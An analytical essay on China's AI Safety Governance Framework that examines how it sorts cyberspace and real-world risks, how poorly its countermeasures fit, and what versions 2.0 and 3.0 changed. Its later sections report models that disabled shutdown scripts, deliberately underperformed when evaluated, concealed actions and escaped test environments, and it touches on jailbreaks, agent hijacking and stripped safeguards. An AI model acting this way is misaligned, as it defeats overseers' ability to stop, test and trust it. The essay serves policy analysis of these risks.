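# Cyberspace and real-world risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

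## What the 2024 framework is and how it sorts risks

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is Chinese guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence. It was written by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. The framework sorts AI risks into categories, pairs each risk with countermeasures, and gives guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Version 1.0 was released on 9 September 2024, and version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks, eight of which fall under "cyberspace risks" and "real-world risks". These eight include office workers entering confidential information into a chatbot and people without expert training building nuclear weapons.

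### Who issued it, and with what force

TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Xinhua describes the committee as a creation of the Standardization Administration, the national standards agency, but in practice it takes direction on AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the CAC as the strongest regulator in those fields, place TC260 under it and write that the CAC guided the framework project. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC orchestrated the release while TC260 led the drafting and gathered views from companies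 and researchers. The committee's ordinary job, according to the research group China Media Project, is to turn high-level cybersecurity policy into detail that industry can follow. TC260 had earlier published instructions for building a "clean" training dataset, free of sensitive political content.

TC260 says the framework's purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of how China thinks the world should govern AI. Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a testing system based on risk levels, AI that always stays under human control, and joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The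 ministry also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

Some of this wording reappears almost unchanged in version 1.0. The supply chain item cites "unilateral coercive measures" as a cause, and the item on cognitive warfare repeats the ministry's complaint about interference in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. A few entries that look odd in a list of technical risks therefore come from diplomacy. Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, said that the framework refined the initiative's ideas on tiered classification and agile governance, and counted it among the year's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

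The framework is not law, so when TC260 writes that developers "should" do something, it is giving advice. Zhang, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* that the framework is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The newsletter AI Safety in China likewise says in its *2024 in Review* that the framework is not a formal standard, and China Media Project calls it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist".

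TC260 recommends that the state register AI systems above a certain computing threshold, along with systems in particular industries. Developers of large models already had to file with internet regulators before offering their products, MLex reported. But Zhang reads that duty as covering only systems that can affect public opinion, and thinks the recommendation could extend to fields such as finance, education and healthcare.

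The committee's advice still carries weight in practice. In January 2025, four months after the framework's release, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Sheehan and Singer take this as evidence that the framework's real audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, despite its diplomatic purpose and official English translation. They were writing about version 2.0, but their evidence comes from version 1.0.

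### One word for safety and security

The "safety" in the framework's title translates *anquan*, which also means "security". Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the intended meaning depends on context and is often still unclear. This blurs the line between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests to many readers abroad and a much broader set of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to control over politically sensitive content. The framework's English wording reflects this ambiguity. TC260's own translation uses "safety" in the title but switches between "AI safety risks" and "safety and security risks" in its headings, while Xinhua announced a "security governance framework".

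The list seems more coherent once *anquan* is read as both "safety" and "security". An English speaker would probably call a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI a safety problem, a stolen model a security problem, and a chip embargo a matter of trade or foreign policy. All three can threaten *anquan*, so a document on the *anquan* of AI can cover them all. TC260 also includes a political risk, that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", the party-state's term for protecting official ideology from challenge.

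The meaning of *anquan* only partly explains how the framework sorts risks. The word covers both accidents and attacks, but TC260 could still have put them in separate categories and chose to divide the risks differently.

### Two layers and four application categories

TC260 looks at risk from two sides, the technology and its use. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems. Application risks arise when people use AI, misuse it or abuse it, and TC260 divides them into four categories. (Geopolitechs credits version 1.0 with a third layer of "derivative risks". That is a slip: the layer first appears in version 2.0.)

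| Layer | Category | Risks in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness; stealing and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; improper or poisoned training data; unregulated annotation; leakage |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors; computing infrastructure; supply chain |
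| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; deception and bypassed authentication; leaks through improper use; cyberattacks; flaws passed on by reused models |
| Application | Real-world | Failures in key sectors; crime; misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
| Application | Cognitive | Information cocoons; cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and the "intelligence divide"; challenges to the traditional social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

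Each layer holds thirteen risks. Among the inherent risks, poor explainability means that nobody can trace how a model arrived at an output, which also makes it hard to correct errors or hold anyone responsible. "Unreliable output" means hallucination, where a model presents something untrue or unreasonable as fact. In an adversarial attack, someone crafts an input to mislead a model. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data. Annotation is the labelling of that data, and careless annotators can build errors and biases into the model. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone plants in software or a model to exploit later.

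In simple cases, the two layers fit together as cause and effect. For example, a model's hallucination is an inherent risk, and the harm to a patient who gets the wrong treatment because a hospital relied on it is a real-world risk. TC260 makes this link in its entry on failures in key sectors. However, it lists the risks in each of the four application categories without defining the categories. China Media Project literally translates the Chinese name of the cyberspace category as "network domain risk", which suggests that TC260 is sorting harms by the domain in which they appear: networks, the world outside them, people's minds, and ethics. That seems the best available reading, but several items fit it badly.

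### The five cyberspace risks

The first risk is **harmful content**. Text, images and other material that AI generates or synthesises can lead to false information, discrimination and bias, leaks of private information, and infringement of rights. TC260 says these can threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security, and create ethical risks. It also describes a second way harm can arise, in which a user enters harmful content and a model without robust security mechanisms responds with illegal or damaging information.

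This entry is more politically important than the ones around it. According to Sheehan and Singer, control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, while privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have been secondary. Controls on such content are also hard to enforce. Researchers at China Media Project found it easy to get Chinese language models to produce material that the state would consider harmful, and got a model from the company iFLYTEK to hallucinate about the Tiananmen massacre.

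**Deception and bypassed authentication** share an entry. When a provider does not clearly label an AI system and its outputs, users may be unable to tell whether they are dealing with AI or where content came from, and so misjudge what is true. Highly realistic synthetic images, audio and video can also get past facial or voice recognition, which makes these identity checks unreliable. TC260 does not discuss the harms that might follow, such as theft from a bank account.

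**Leaks through improper use** do not require an attacker. Staff at a government agency or company enter internal data or industrial information into an AI model, and work secrets (internal government matters that fall short of state secrets), business secrets or other sensitive data leak out. TC260 does not specify how the data gets from the model to an outsider. It might happen through the provider's stored logs or through later training on users' inputs. TC260 attributes the leak to the employee's failure to use the service "in a regulated and proper manner".

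**Cyberattacks** are the fourth risk. Attackers can use AI to automate attacks or make them more efficient. TC260's examples are finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. According to TC260, AI lowers the skill needed to attack, so more people can do it, and makes defence harder.

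The last risk in the category is **flaws passed on by reused models**. Many AI products start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers re-engineer or fine-tune (train further). Models built this way can inherit the foundation model's security flaws. TC260 describes the cause and how the flaws spread, but not the final harm, which would depend on what each downstream product does. The entry fits awkwardly in a list of application risks because the flaws can spread without anyone misusing anything. It would fit quite naturally in the inherent layer, beside defects and backdoors.

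### The three real-world risks

The framework lists three items under "real-world risks." The common shorthand for the category, risks to physical systems and infrastructure, roughly describes only one of them. Zhang conveys the category's range better by asking whether self-driving cars will affect traffic safety, whether criminals will use AI, and whether anyone will use it to make nuclear weapons.

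**Failures in key sectors** appear in the framework under the title "Inducing traditional economic and social security risks". The harms are old, but AI is a new cause of them. The item covers finance, energy, telecommunications, traffic and "people's livelihoods", with self-driving and AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment as examples. A model may hallucinate or make a bad decision, or a system may degrade, stop or go out of control because someone has used it improperly or attacked it. Either kind of failure can harm users' personal safety and property, as well as economic and social stability. Even this item is not purely physical, since it includes financial harms such as those from a wrong credit decision.

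**Crime** is the second item. AI can teach criminal techniques, help conceal illegal acts and create tools for committing them. TC260 ties this to "traditional" crime, meaning offences related to terrorism, violence, gambling (illegal in mainland China) and drugs. It doesn't mention fraud here, although AI-generated voices and faces can clearly aid it. The closest entry, on deception and bypassed authentication, is in the cyberspace category. TC260 doesn't specify victims or damage beyond the crimes themselves.

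**Misuse of dual-use items and technologies** is the gravest of the three. Dual-use items and technologies have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. For example, the chemistry used to make a medicine may also be used to make a poison. TC260 is concerned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. AI could also help to design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Such misuse could harm national security, economic security and public health.

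Entries like this one drew much of the foreign interest in version 1.0. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, described the treatment of frontier risks (those from the most advanced systems) as substantial, citing biological weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI. It also found that the technical countermeasures included few provisions aimed at these risks.

### Cognitive and ethical risks

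Cognitive risks concern what people see and believe. The first is the "information cocoon", similar to a filter bubble, in which AI collects data on users' habits and preferences and shows them more content that matches. The second is "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to make and spread fake news or extremist content, interfere in another country's affairs, or shape public values through social media bots.

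TC260 classes three quite different kinds of risk as ethical. AI can label and categorise people in ways that lead to systematic discrimination, and can widen an "intelligence divide" between regions. It can unsettle the "traditional social order" by transforming industries and changing views on employment, fertility and education. And it may one day acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

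### Where the categories overlap

Hacking is the clearest example of a risk that falls into two categories. TC260 lists the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities under cyberspace risks, as a form of cyberattack, and again under real-world risks, as a feature of cyber weapons. The difference may be one of scale. Phishing and password cracking are everyday crimes, while a weapon that can hit a wide range of targets sounds like a concern for the military or the intelligence services. Grading the two differently would be reasonable, but TC260 never defines the boundary between them, so someone classifying an automated hacking tool could defend either category.

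Other subjects are scattered more widely. Bias appears as a flaw in models, as a feature of harmful content and as a social injustice. Hallucination is listed as an inherent risk and again as a cause of failures in key sectors, and false information appears under both content and cognitive warfare. Some of this repetition is expected in a two-layer scheme, because a flaw belongs in one layer and its consequence in the other. Repetition within the application layer is harder to justify, since the four categories are supposed to divide that layer up.

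The headings can also mislead readers about infrastructure, which the framework covers in two places. It puts a power grid that relies on AI under real-world risks, but the computing infrastructure that AI runs on under inherent risks. The dangers to computing infrastructure are attackers who waste computing resources and threats that spread from one part of the system to another. The inherent risks also include disruption to the supply of chips, software and tools, which TC260 attributes to technology barriers and export restrictions imposed by "certain countries". On that account, the supply risk comes from foreign governments and has little to do with any flaw in the technology.

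The framework places AI seizing control at the very end of the ethical risks, which is stranger still. China Media Project treats the item as a "final flourish" on a list of more practical worries, and its position does give that impression. Yet a system that gathers resources and copies itself would be acting on networks and in the physical world, so the damage would hardly be confined to ethics. The phrase "loss of control" does appear under real-world risks, in the entry on key sectors, but it is listed with degraded performance and interrupted service and seems to mean an ordinary malfunction. A reader who looked for catastrophic risks only in the real-world category would find weapons of mass destruction but not rogue AI.

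## The countermeasures and how well they fit the risks

TC260 offers three kinds of response to the 26 risks in version 1.0. Section 4 of the framework contains technical measures for AI developers, service providers and users. Section 5 contains ten governance measures, such as registering AI systems and training safety specialists. TC260 mostly doesn't name who should carry these out. Section 6 gives separate guidelines to developers, service providers, general users and users in "key areas". The key areas are government departments, critical information infrastructure (networks and systems the country depends on, such as the power grid's) and fields that directly affect public safety or health.

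A table at the end of the framework pairs every risk with technical and governance measures. Several of the pairings are hard to defend, and the table leaves out the guidelines in section 6, although they contain some of the most practical advice in the document.

### The technical measures

TC260 proposes two technical measures against cyberspace risks. One is a mechanism to protect a running model from interference and tampering, so that its outputs stay reliable. The other is a "data safeguard" meant to ensure that an AI system complies with the law when it outputs sensitive personal information or "important data", a legal term for data that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked.

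The framework also proposes two measures against real-world risks. Providers should limit a service to what the user needs it for and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent high-risk uses such as making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles.

Under the measures for data, developers should also guard against weapons-making by selecting training data strictly and excluding sensitive data about the same weapons. This is presumably because a model can't easily provide information it wasn't trained on. But TC260 doesn't define "sensitive", and the line is hard to draw because much of the knowledge behind a chemical weapon is ordinary chemistry. With a narrow exclusion, a capable model could still work out some of the missing information, but a broad one would make the model worse at legitimate science.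 Filtering the training data also doesn't control what a model looks up later through a search tool.

End-use tracing has a different weakness, since it only works if someone can observe the user. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor accounts and requests, but once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can run a private copy, and the developer may never learn what it is used for. Yet TC260 also recommends open-sourcing AI technologies to strengthen the supply chain. Version 1.0 doesn't explain how to trace end use while encouraging open release.

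### Testing the table

For the eight cyberspace and real-world risks, TC260's English table gives these technical measures:

| Risk | Technical measure in the table |
|---|---|
| Harmful content | Protect the model from tampering |
| Deception and bypassed authentication | Protect the model from tampering |
| Leaks through improper use | Safeguard sensitive data in outputs |
| Cyberattacks | Protect the model from tampering |
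| Flaws passed on by reused models | Protect the model from tampering; safeguard sensitive data in outputs |
| Failures in key sectors | Trace end use |
| Crime | Limit services; trace end use |
| Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Limit services; trace end use |

The entry for cyberattacks is the clearest mismatch. The risk is that someone will use a working model to attack other people, but the measure protects the model from tampering. That doesn't stop a criminal from asking a chatbot to write phishing emails.

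On a more generous reading, "interference" might include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Protection against jailbreaks would stop some attackers, but only where the developer had already trained the model to refuse their requests. Removing features that people might abuse would fit the risk better, but TC260 recommends this only against real-world risks. An automated hacking tool therefore gets different countermeasures depending on whether someone classes it as a cyberattack or a cyber weapon.

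The table's countermeasure for deception, protecting models from tampering, fits no better. It doesn't help a bank whose voice check is defeated by a convincing fake voice, because the model that produced the voice is doing what its developer built it to do. Clear labels on outputs would help with the other half of this risk, which is that users can't tell whether they are dealing with AI. TC260 includes labelling among its technical measures, but the table pairs it with defects and backdoors.

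Employees leak secrets by entering them into a model, but the data safeguard controls only the model's output. It could stop a chatbot from repeating one company's secrets to another company's staff, but it would not affect the copy in the provider's logs.

The only countermeasure listed for failures in key sectors is end-use tracing. Tracing could help if, for instance, it alerted a provider that a hospital was making diagnoses with a general-purpose chatbot, but it wouldn't help when an approved system hallucinates or comes under attack. The obvious remedy is the "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" that TC260 recommends for AI in critical information infrastructure and other key sectors. But TC260 lists these under ethical risks, as a response to disruption of the social order and to AI becoming uncontrollable. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of a way to shut down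 a rogue system, but a failing power grid would need the same kind of control.

The countermeasures for the weapons risk fit best, since both address misuse and one explicitly mentions weapons of mass destruction. But the table lists another relevant measure, excluding weapons-related training data, under poisoned data and data leakage instead.

A clerical error could explain one or two of these pairings, but probably not the whole pattern. TC260 wrote its technical measures category by category, and the table matches each risk only with measures from its own category, even when a measure from another category would fit well. Five quite different cyberspace risks therefore share two measures.

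The governance column is too broad to correct this. It lists the same five measures for all thirteen application risks, from phishing emails to missiles. The measures are tiered management, traceability of services, training for specialists, public education and oversight, and international cooperation.

### What the rest of the document adds

TC260 could fairly reply that the table is only an index and that readers should judge the countermeasures by the full text. The most important governance measure is tiered management, under which the state would classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and base testing on the level of risk. TC260 also wants requirements for particular users and situations, which could cover a hospital or a power company far better than end-use tracing does.

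The same measure includes a proposal to register powerful systems and those in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance. But TC260 doesn't give a computing threshold or a unit for measuring one, and it doesn't list the industries. Until a regulator supplies these details, a developer can't tell whether its model would have to be registered.

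The countermeasures also narrow some of the gaps in the cyberspace entries. TC260 says service providers should monitor risks in real time and reserve a contractual right to end a service when they detect misuse. This covers customers who use a chatbot for hacking, but not people who run a downloaded model. General users should avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, and users in key areas should follow confidentiality rules and encrypt sensitive data, which is closer to the real cause of workplace leaks. Providers who build on other companies' models should check that responsibility can be traced back through each of those models. For deception, TC260 recommends digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public, along with standards for visible and hidden labels on their output.

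TC260 also says developers should run regular safety tests, but it doesn't ask them to test whether a model can help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. That omission supports AI Safety in China's criticism about frontier risks, though the newsletter also credited TC260 for calling for explainability research, the sharing of incident information and international standards. These measures might help over time, but none would stop a particular user from misusing a model today.

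The reply is strongest on failures in key sectors, where the guidelines tell each party to prepare for a breakdown.

### An example: an attack on electricity dispatch

Suppose a grid company uses an AI system for dispatch, which means continuously deciding how much electricity each power station should generate. An attacker feeds the system false demand readings, so it orders too little power and part of a city loses electricity.

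The blackout is a real-world risk, a failure in a key sector. TC260 lists energy among those sectors and external attack among the causes. One or more inherent risks also contributed to the blackout. If the attacker crafted the readings to mislead the model, this was an adversarial attack, and weak robustness helped it succeed. If the attacker got in through a software flaw, the entry on defects and backdoors also applies. If the attacker used AI to find that flaw, the incident also includes a cyberspace risk.

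The table's only measure for the blackout itself is end-use tracing, which is close to useless here because the system's location and function are already known. For the adversarial attack, it lists secure development standards, which are relevant but have to be in place long before the attack. Two other measures fit much better: the emergency control that TC260 lists under ethical risks, and the protection from tampering listed under cyberspace risks. Protection from tampering does little against people who use AI to attack, but a grid needs it when the AI is the target.

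The guidelines in section 6 make it clearer who should act:

- **The developer** should evaluate how well the product tolerates outside interference and tell the provider and users about its limits. It should also be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product.
- **The service provider** should assess whether the system can withstand attacks and faults, and make sure that a minimum level of function survives. It should promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.
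- **The grid company**, as a user in a key area, should assess and grade the risks before adopting the system, audit it regularly, and strengthen its own network security. It should keep the system under human control and avoid relying on it completely. After an accident it should be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods.

TC260 also calls for a national mechanism for AI emergencies, with plans and drills, but doesn't say which agency should run it. In the blackout, keeping human dispatchers in practice, the last item on the grid company's list, matters most. Without practiced dispatchers, the company would have nobody to take over while engineers isolate the AI system.

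All of this is advice, and the grid company's clearest legal duty here comes instead from the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Inside Privacy (2025), a legal blog, explains that the rules cover anyone who builds or operates a network in China, or provides services through one. They divide incidents into four levels of severity. Operators have at most four hours after discovering a "relatively major" incident to report it. An incident that causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is one example. They must also submit a full report within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

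A city blackout could easily pass that threshold, and the duty to report it would apply whether or not the failed system contained AI. So these rules reinforce TC260's advice on reporting, but not its advice to keep a human fallback.

### What became binding or standard

Since TC260 released version 1.0, Chinese authorities have turned several of its themes into rules and standards. Most of these concern cyberspace risks.

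Content labelling came first, with draft rules for AI-generated text, images, audio and video that the CAC published on 14 September 2024, five days after the framework's release. According to AI Safety in China, the draft required both visible and invisible marks and made online platforms responsible for adding warnings to synthetic content. The labelling standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as already in force address deception and, less directly, harmful content. They help honest companies inform their users, but a fraudster who clones a voice to get past a bank's checks will not label the recording.

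GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), goes into far more detail. This national standard for generative AI services, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing process for services that can influence public opinion. TC260 proposed the standard and administers it.

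The standard lists 31 types of safety risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, and twelve concern commercial violations or other people's rights. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31. Providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also monitor inputs for attacks on the model, and let users opt out of having their inputs used for training in no more than about four clicks. These provisions all deal with cyberspace risks and are much more specific than the framework's two technical measures.

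Real-world risks get less attention. The last two of the 31 types are inaccurate and unreliable content in services with higher safety needs, such as automatic control and medical information. Providers of services for critical infrastructure must have protection suited to the level of risk, and all providers must have backups and recovery plans. None of the 31 types explicitly covers help with weapons or hacking. The standard also defines a generative AI service as one that generates content for the public, so it probably wouldn't apply to a dispatch system inside a grid company's control room. In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

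**The Cybersecurity Law amendments**, in effect since 1 January 2026, are binding but contain little about AI. Inside Privacy notes that the law now mentions AI for the first time, in an article that provides for state support for research, computing infrastructure, ethical norms and safety oversight. The article contains no way to implement these. The other changes strengthen enforcement. Fines can now reach 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual, and the authorities can act against any conduct abroad that endangers China's network security, whereas before they could act only if it harmed critical infrastructure. The amendments therefore mainly address cyberspace risks, especially cyberattacks and leaks. They also affect real-world risks where a network failure disrupts something like the power supply.

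Two mandatory AI standards were in preparation in 2026, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. One covers "anthropomorphic" services, meaning AI that interacts with people in a humanlike way. Its drafters are working on privacy and content safety, which fall under cyberspace risks, and on over-reliance on AI, which fits neither the cyberspace nor the real-world category well. They expect approval in April 2027.

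The other covers AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. Its provisions on permissions, data collection and the protection of inputs and outputs address cyberspace risks. Those on human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown could also limit real-world harm. Some of the organisations involved object that the technology is immature, that the definition of an agent is still unclear, and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

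A proposal on how agents process data, separate from the two mandatory standards, comes closest to addressing the electricity example. For high-impact uses, including those involving critical infrastructure, SESEC reports that it would require stronger controls and, where necessary, verification by two people.

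## What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

TC260 has revised the framework every September since its first release. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added a third layer of risks, a way to grade risks by severity, and a principle about keeping AI under human control. Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, places particular emphasis on AI agents, which Chinese drafters are also trying to cover with a mandatory standard. Both revisions are still guidance. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators may nonetheless use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee companies.

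### The derivative risks

Derivative risks are harms that wide use of AI may cause to society and the environment. The English contents page of version 3.0 also calls them "secondary". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation as examples. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes TC260's warning that labour is losing value as capital, technology and data gain importance. TC260 also worries that the disorderly construction of computing infrastructure is using up electricity, land and water, and that people will become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI.

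Some of the new layer comes from version 1.0's ethical risks. The passage on the "traditional social order" and the warning that AI might compete with humans for control each closely follow an item in that category. The remaining ethical item, on discrimination and the "intelligence divide", seems to have moved at least in part, since SESEC counts the amplification of bias among the derivative risks. Neither SESEC nor Jiang mentions any cyberspace or real-world items as part of the new layer, and Jiang still describes the weapons entry as one of the framework's "real-world threats".

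Rogue AI is no longer classed under ethics, where it was an odd fit. Its new category is not a much better fit, because the other risks there include unemployment and water use, which have little in common with a system that copies itself across networks.

### Weapons knowledge

A year before version 2.0, TC260 had already named AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as risks. It had also asked developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. But Hong gives it too much credit by writing, in a commentary that Sheehan and Singer translate, that it brought existential risks such as these into policy considerations.

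TC260 added an explanation of how models acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers train models on very broad datasets, which may include the basics of these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model before the model answers. Extremists or terrorists could exploit both. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

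TC260 again recommends excluding sensitive data from training, but this doesn't address the retrieval risk the framework now describes. To address it, a provider would have to control which documents the search software can reach, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In it, TC260 expands the 2024 warning about flaws that reused models inherit, and adds a warning that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models" from open ones.

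TC260 responded by calling for better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does not address the new risk at all, because a criminal can retrain a sound model as easily as a flawed one.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later, is more precise. Its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy once a problem is found. The entry also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety rules alone, outsiders find those rules hard to audit, and users cannot adjust them. TC260 therefore avoids concluding that closed models are safer, which suits an industry that has invested heavily in open ones.

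Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and deploy the models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This argument is reasonable, but TC260's concern remains because attackers can use the same access to remove a model's safeguards.

### Preventing loss of control

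"Loss of control" translates *shikong*, a word Chinese writers use loosely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. In general use, it can mean that a machine stops working according to its rules or its users' wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage it. The word therefore covers both a self-driving car that brakes for no reason and, more seriously, a system that prevents its operators from switching it off.

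In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang thinks the core aim has moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control in 2023, so the practical advice in version 2.0 is more of an advance than the aim. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

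TC260 presumably borrowed the term "circuit breaker" from electrical engineering or stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. An AI circuit breaker would automatically stop a system that crossed a set limit, while one-click control would leave the decision to an operator. Both are more concrete versions of the emergency measures TC260 recommended in 2024.

Version 3.0 includes evidence of how such a switch could fail. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Other models recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, and got into real systems outside it. TC260 doesn't name the models or the reports. If a model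 can edit its own off switch, the switch has to be somewhere the model can't reach. Test results are also less trustworthy if a model hides its abilities.

The concern has some independent support. Concordia AI, which runs its own safety evaluations, announced in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

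TC260 goes further in the preface to version 3.0, warning that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, with models optimising and improving themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control, and says the question needs attention and vigilance. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this warning and from recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments. Thorbecke wants the United States and China to slow their race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information.

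### Grading the risks

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems but gave no scale. In version 2.0, it introduced a five-level scale for the risks themselves: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and how widely people use it.

Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the risk-grading scheme into a formal standard, which SESEC lists as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", but note that TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt it. TC260 also issued guidelines that month for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. These guidelines apply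 after an incident, whereas risk grading is meant to guide precautions beforehand.

The three factors work well for an AI system that dispatches electricity. Even if only one company runs it, a city depends on it, so the scenario alone should raise the grade. The factors work less well for weapons. If someone uses a private copy of an open-weight model to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, the scale is one user, and the developer could not have known the scenario when it released the model. Only the level of intelligence would indicate danger. The standard will need to specify whether developers should grade such a model by its intended use or by the worst plausible one.

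TC260 keeps the same three factors in version 3.0 and says that countermeasures should be based on the grade. This could correct the uniform governance measures in the 2024 table, which were one of its worst features.

### Agents, robots and cyberattacks in version 3.0

Agents had become a pressing concern for Chinese regulators by the time TC260 wrote version 3.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, prompted a surge of policy attention, including warnings from several government agencies. TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety.

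In 2024, TC260 grouped application risks by the domain in which harm appears. The version 3.0 list instead begins with two kinds of system, agents and "embodied" AI (robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls), followed by AI's impact on cybersecurity.

For agents, TC260 describes four risks:

- An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials or impersonate it. It could then carry out sensitive operations or open files that it has no right to see.
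- It may misunderstand what the user wants or drift from the task, and an attacker may hijack its goal.
- The tools and plug-ins that it calls may be malicious, or may return contaminated data.
- Its memory may be inaccurate, or an attacker may corrupt or steal it, which can lead to bad decisions or leaks.

These are mostly cyberspace risks as the 2024 version of the framework defined them, but an agent can act on a corrupted instruction that a chatbot could only repeat.

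The sensors in embodied AI systems can misread their surroundings because of an attack, a change in light or a blocked view. In factories, operating theatres and traffic, a hallucinated decision or a hardware fault can injure people or destroy property. Close contact with people, as in care work, adds the risks of emotional manipulation, violated physical boundaries and unclear responsibility for accidents. TC260's last concern is that a fault or intrusion in one machine can spread through a connected group, such as warehouse robots or vehicles, and paralyse the whole system. Version 1.0 covered physical failure in much less detail, with a single item on key sectors.

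The cybersecurity entries build on the 2024 warning that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack. TC260 now says that an attacker can launch a complex operation by giving orders in ordinary language, and could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail. Uneven AI development could also upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities.

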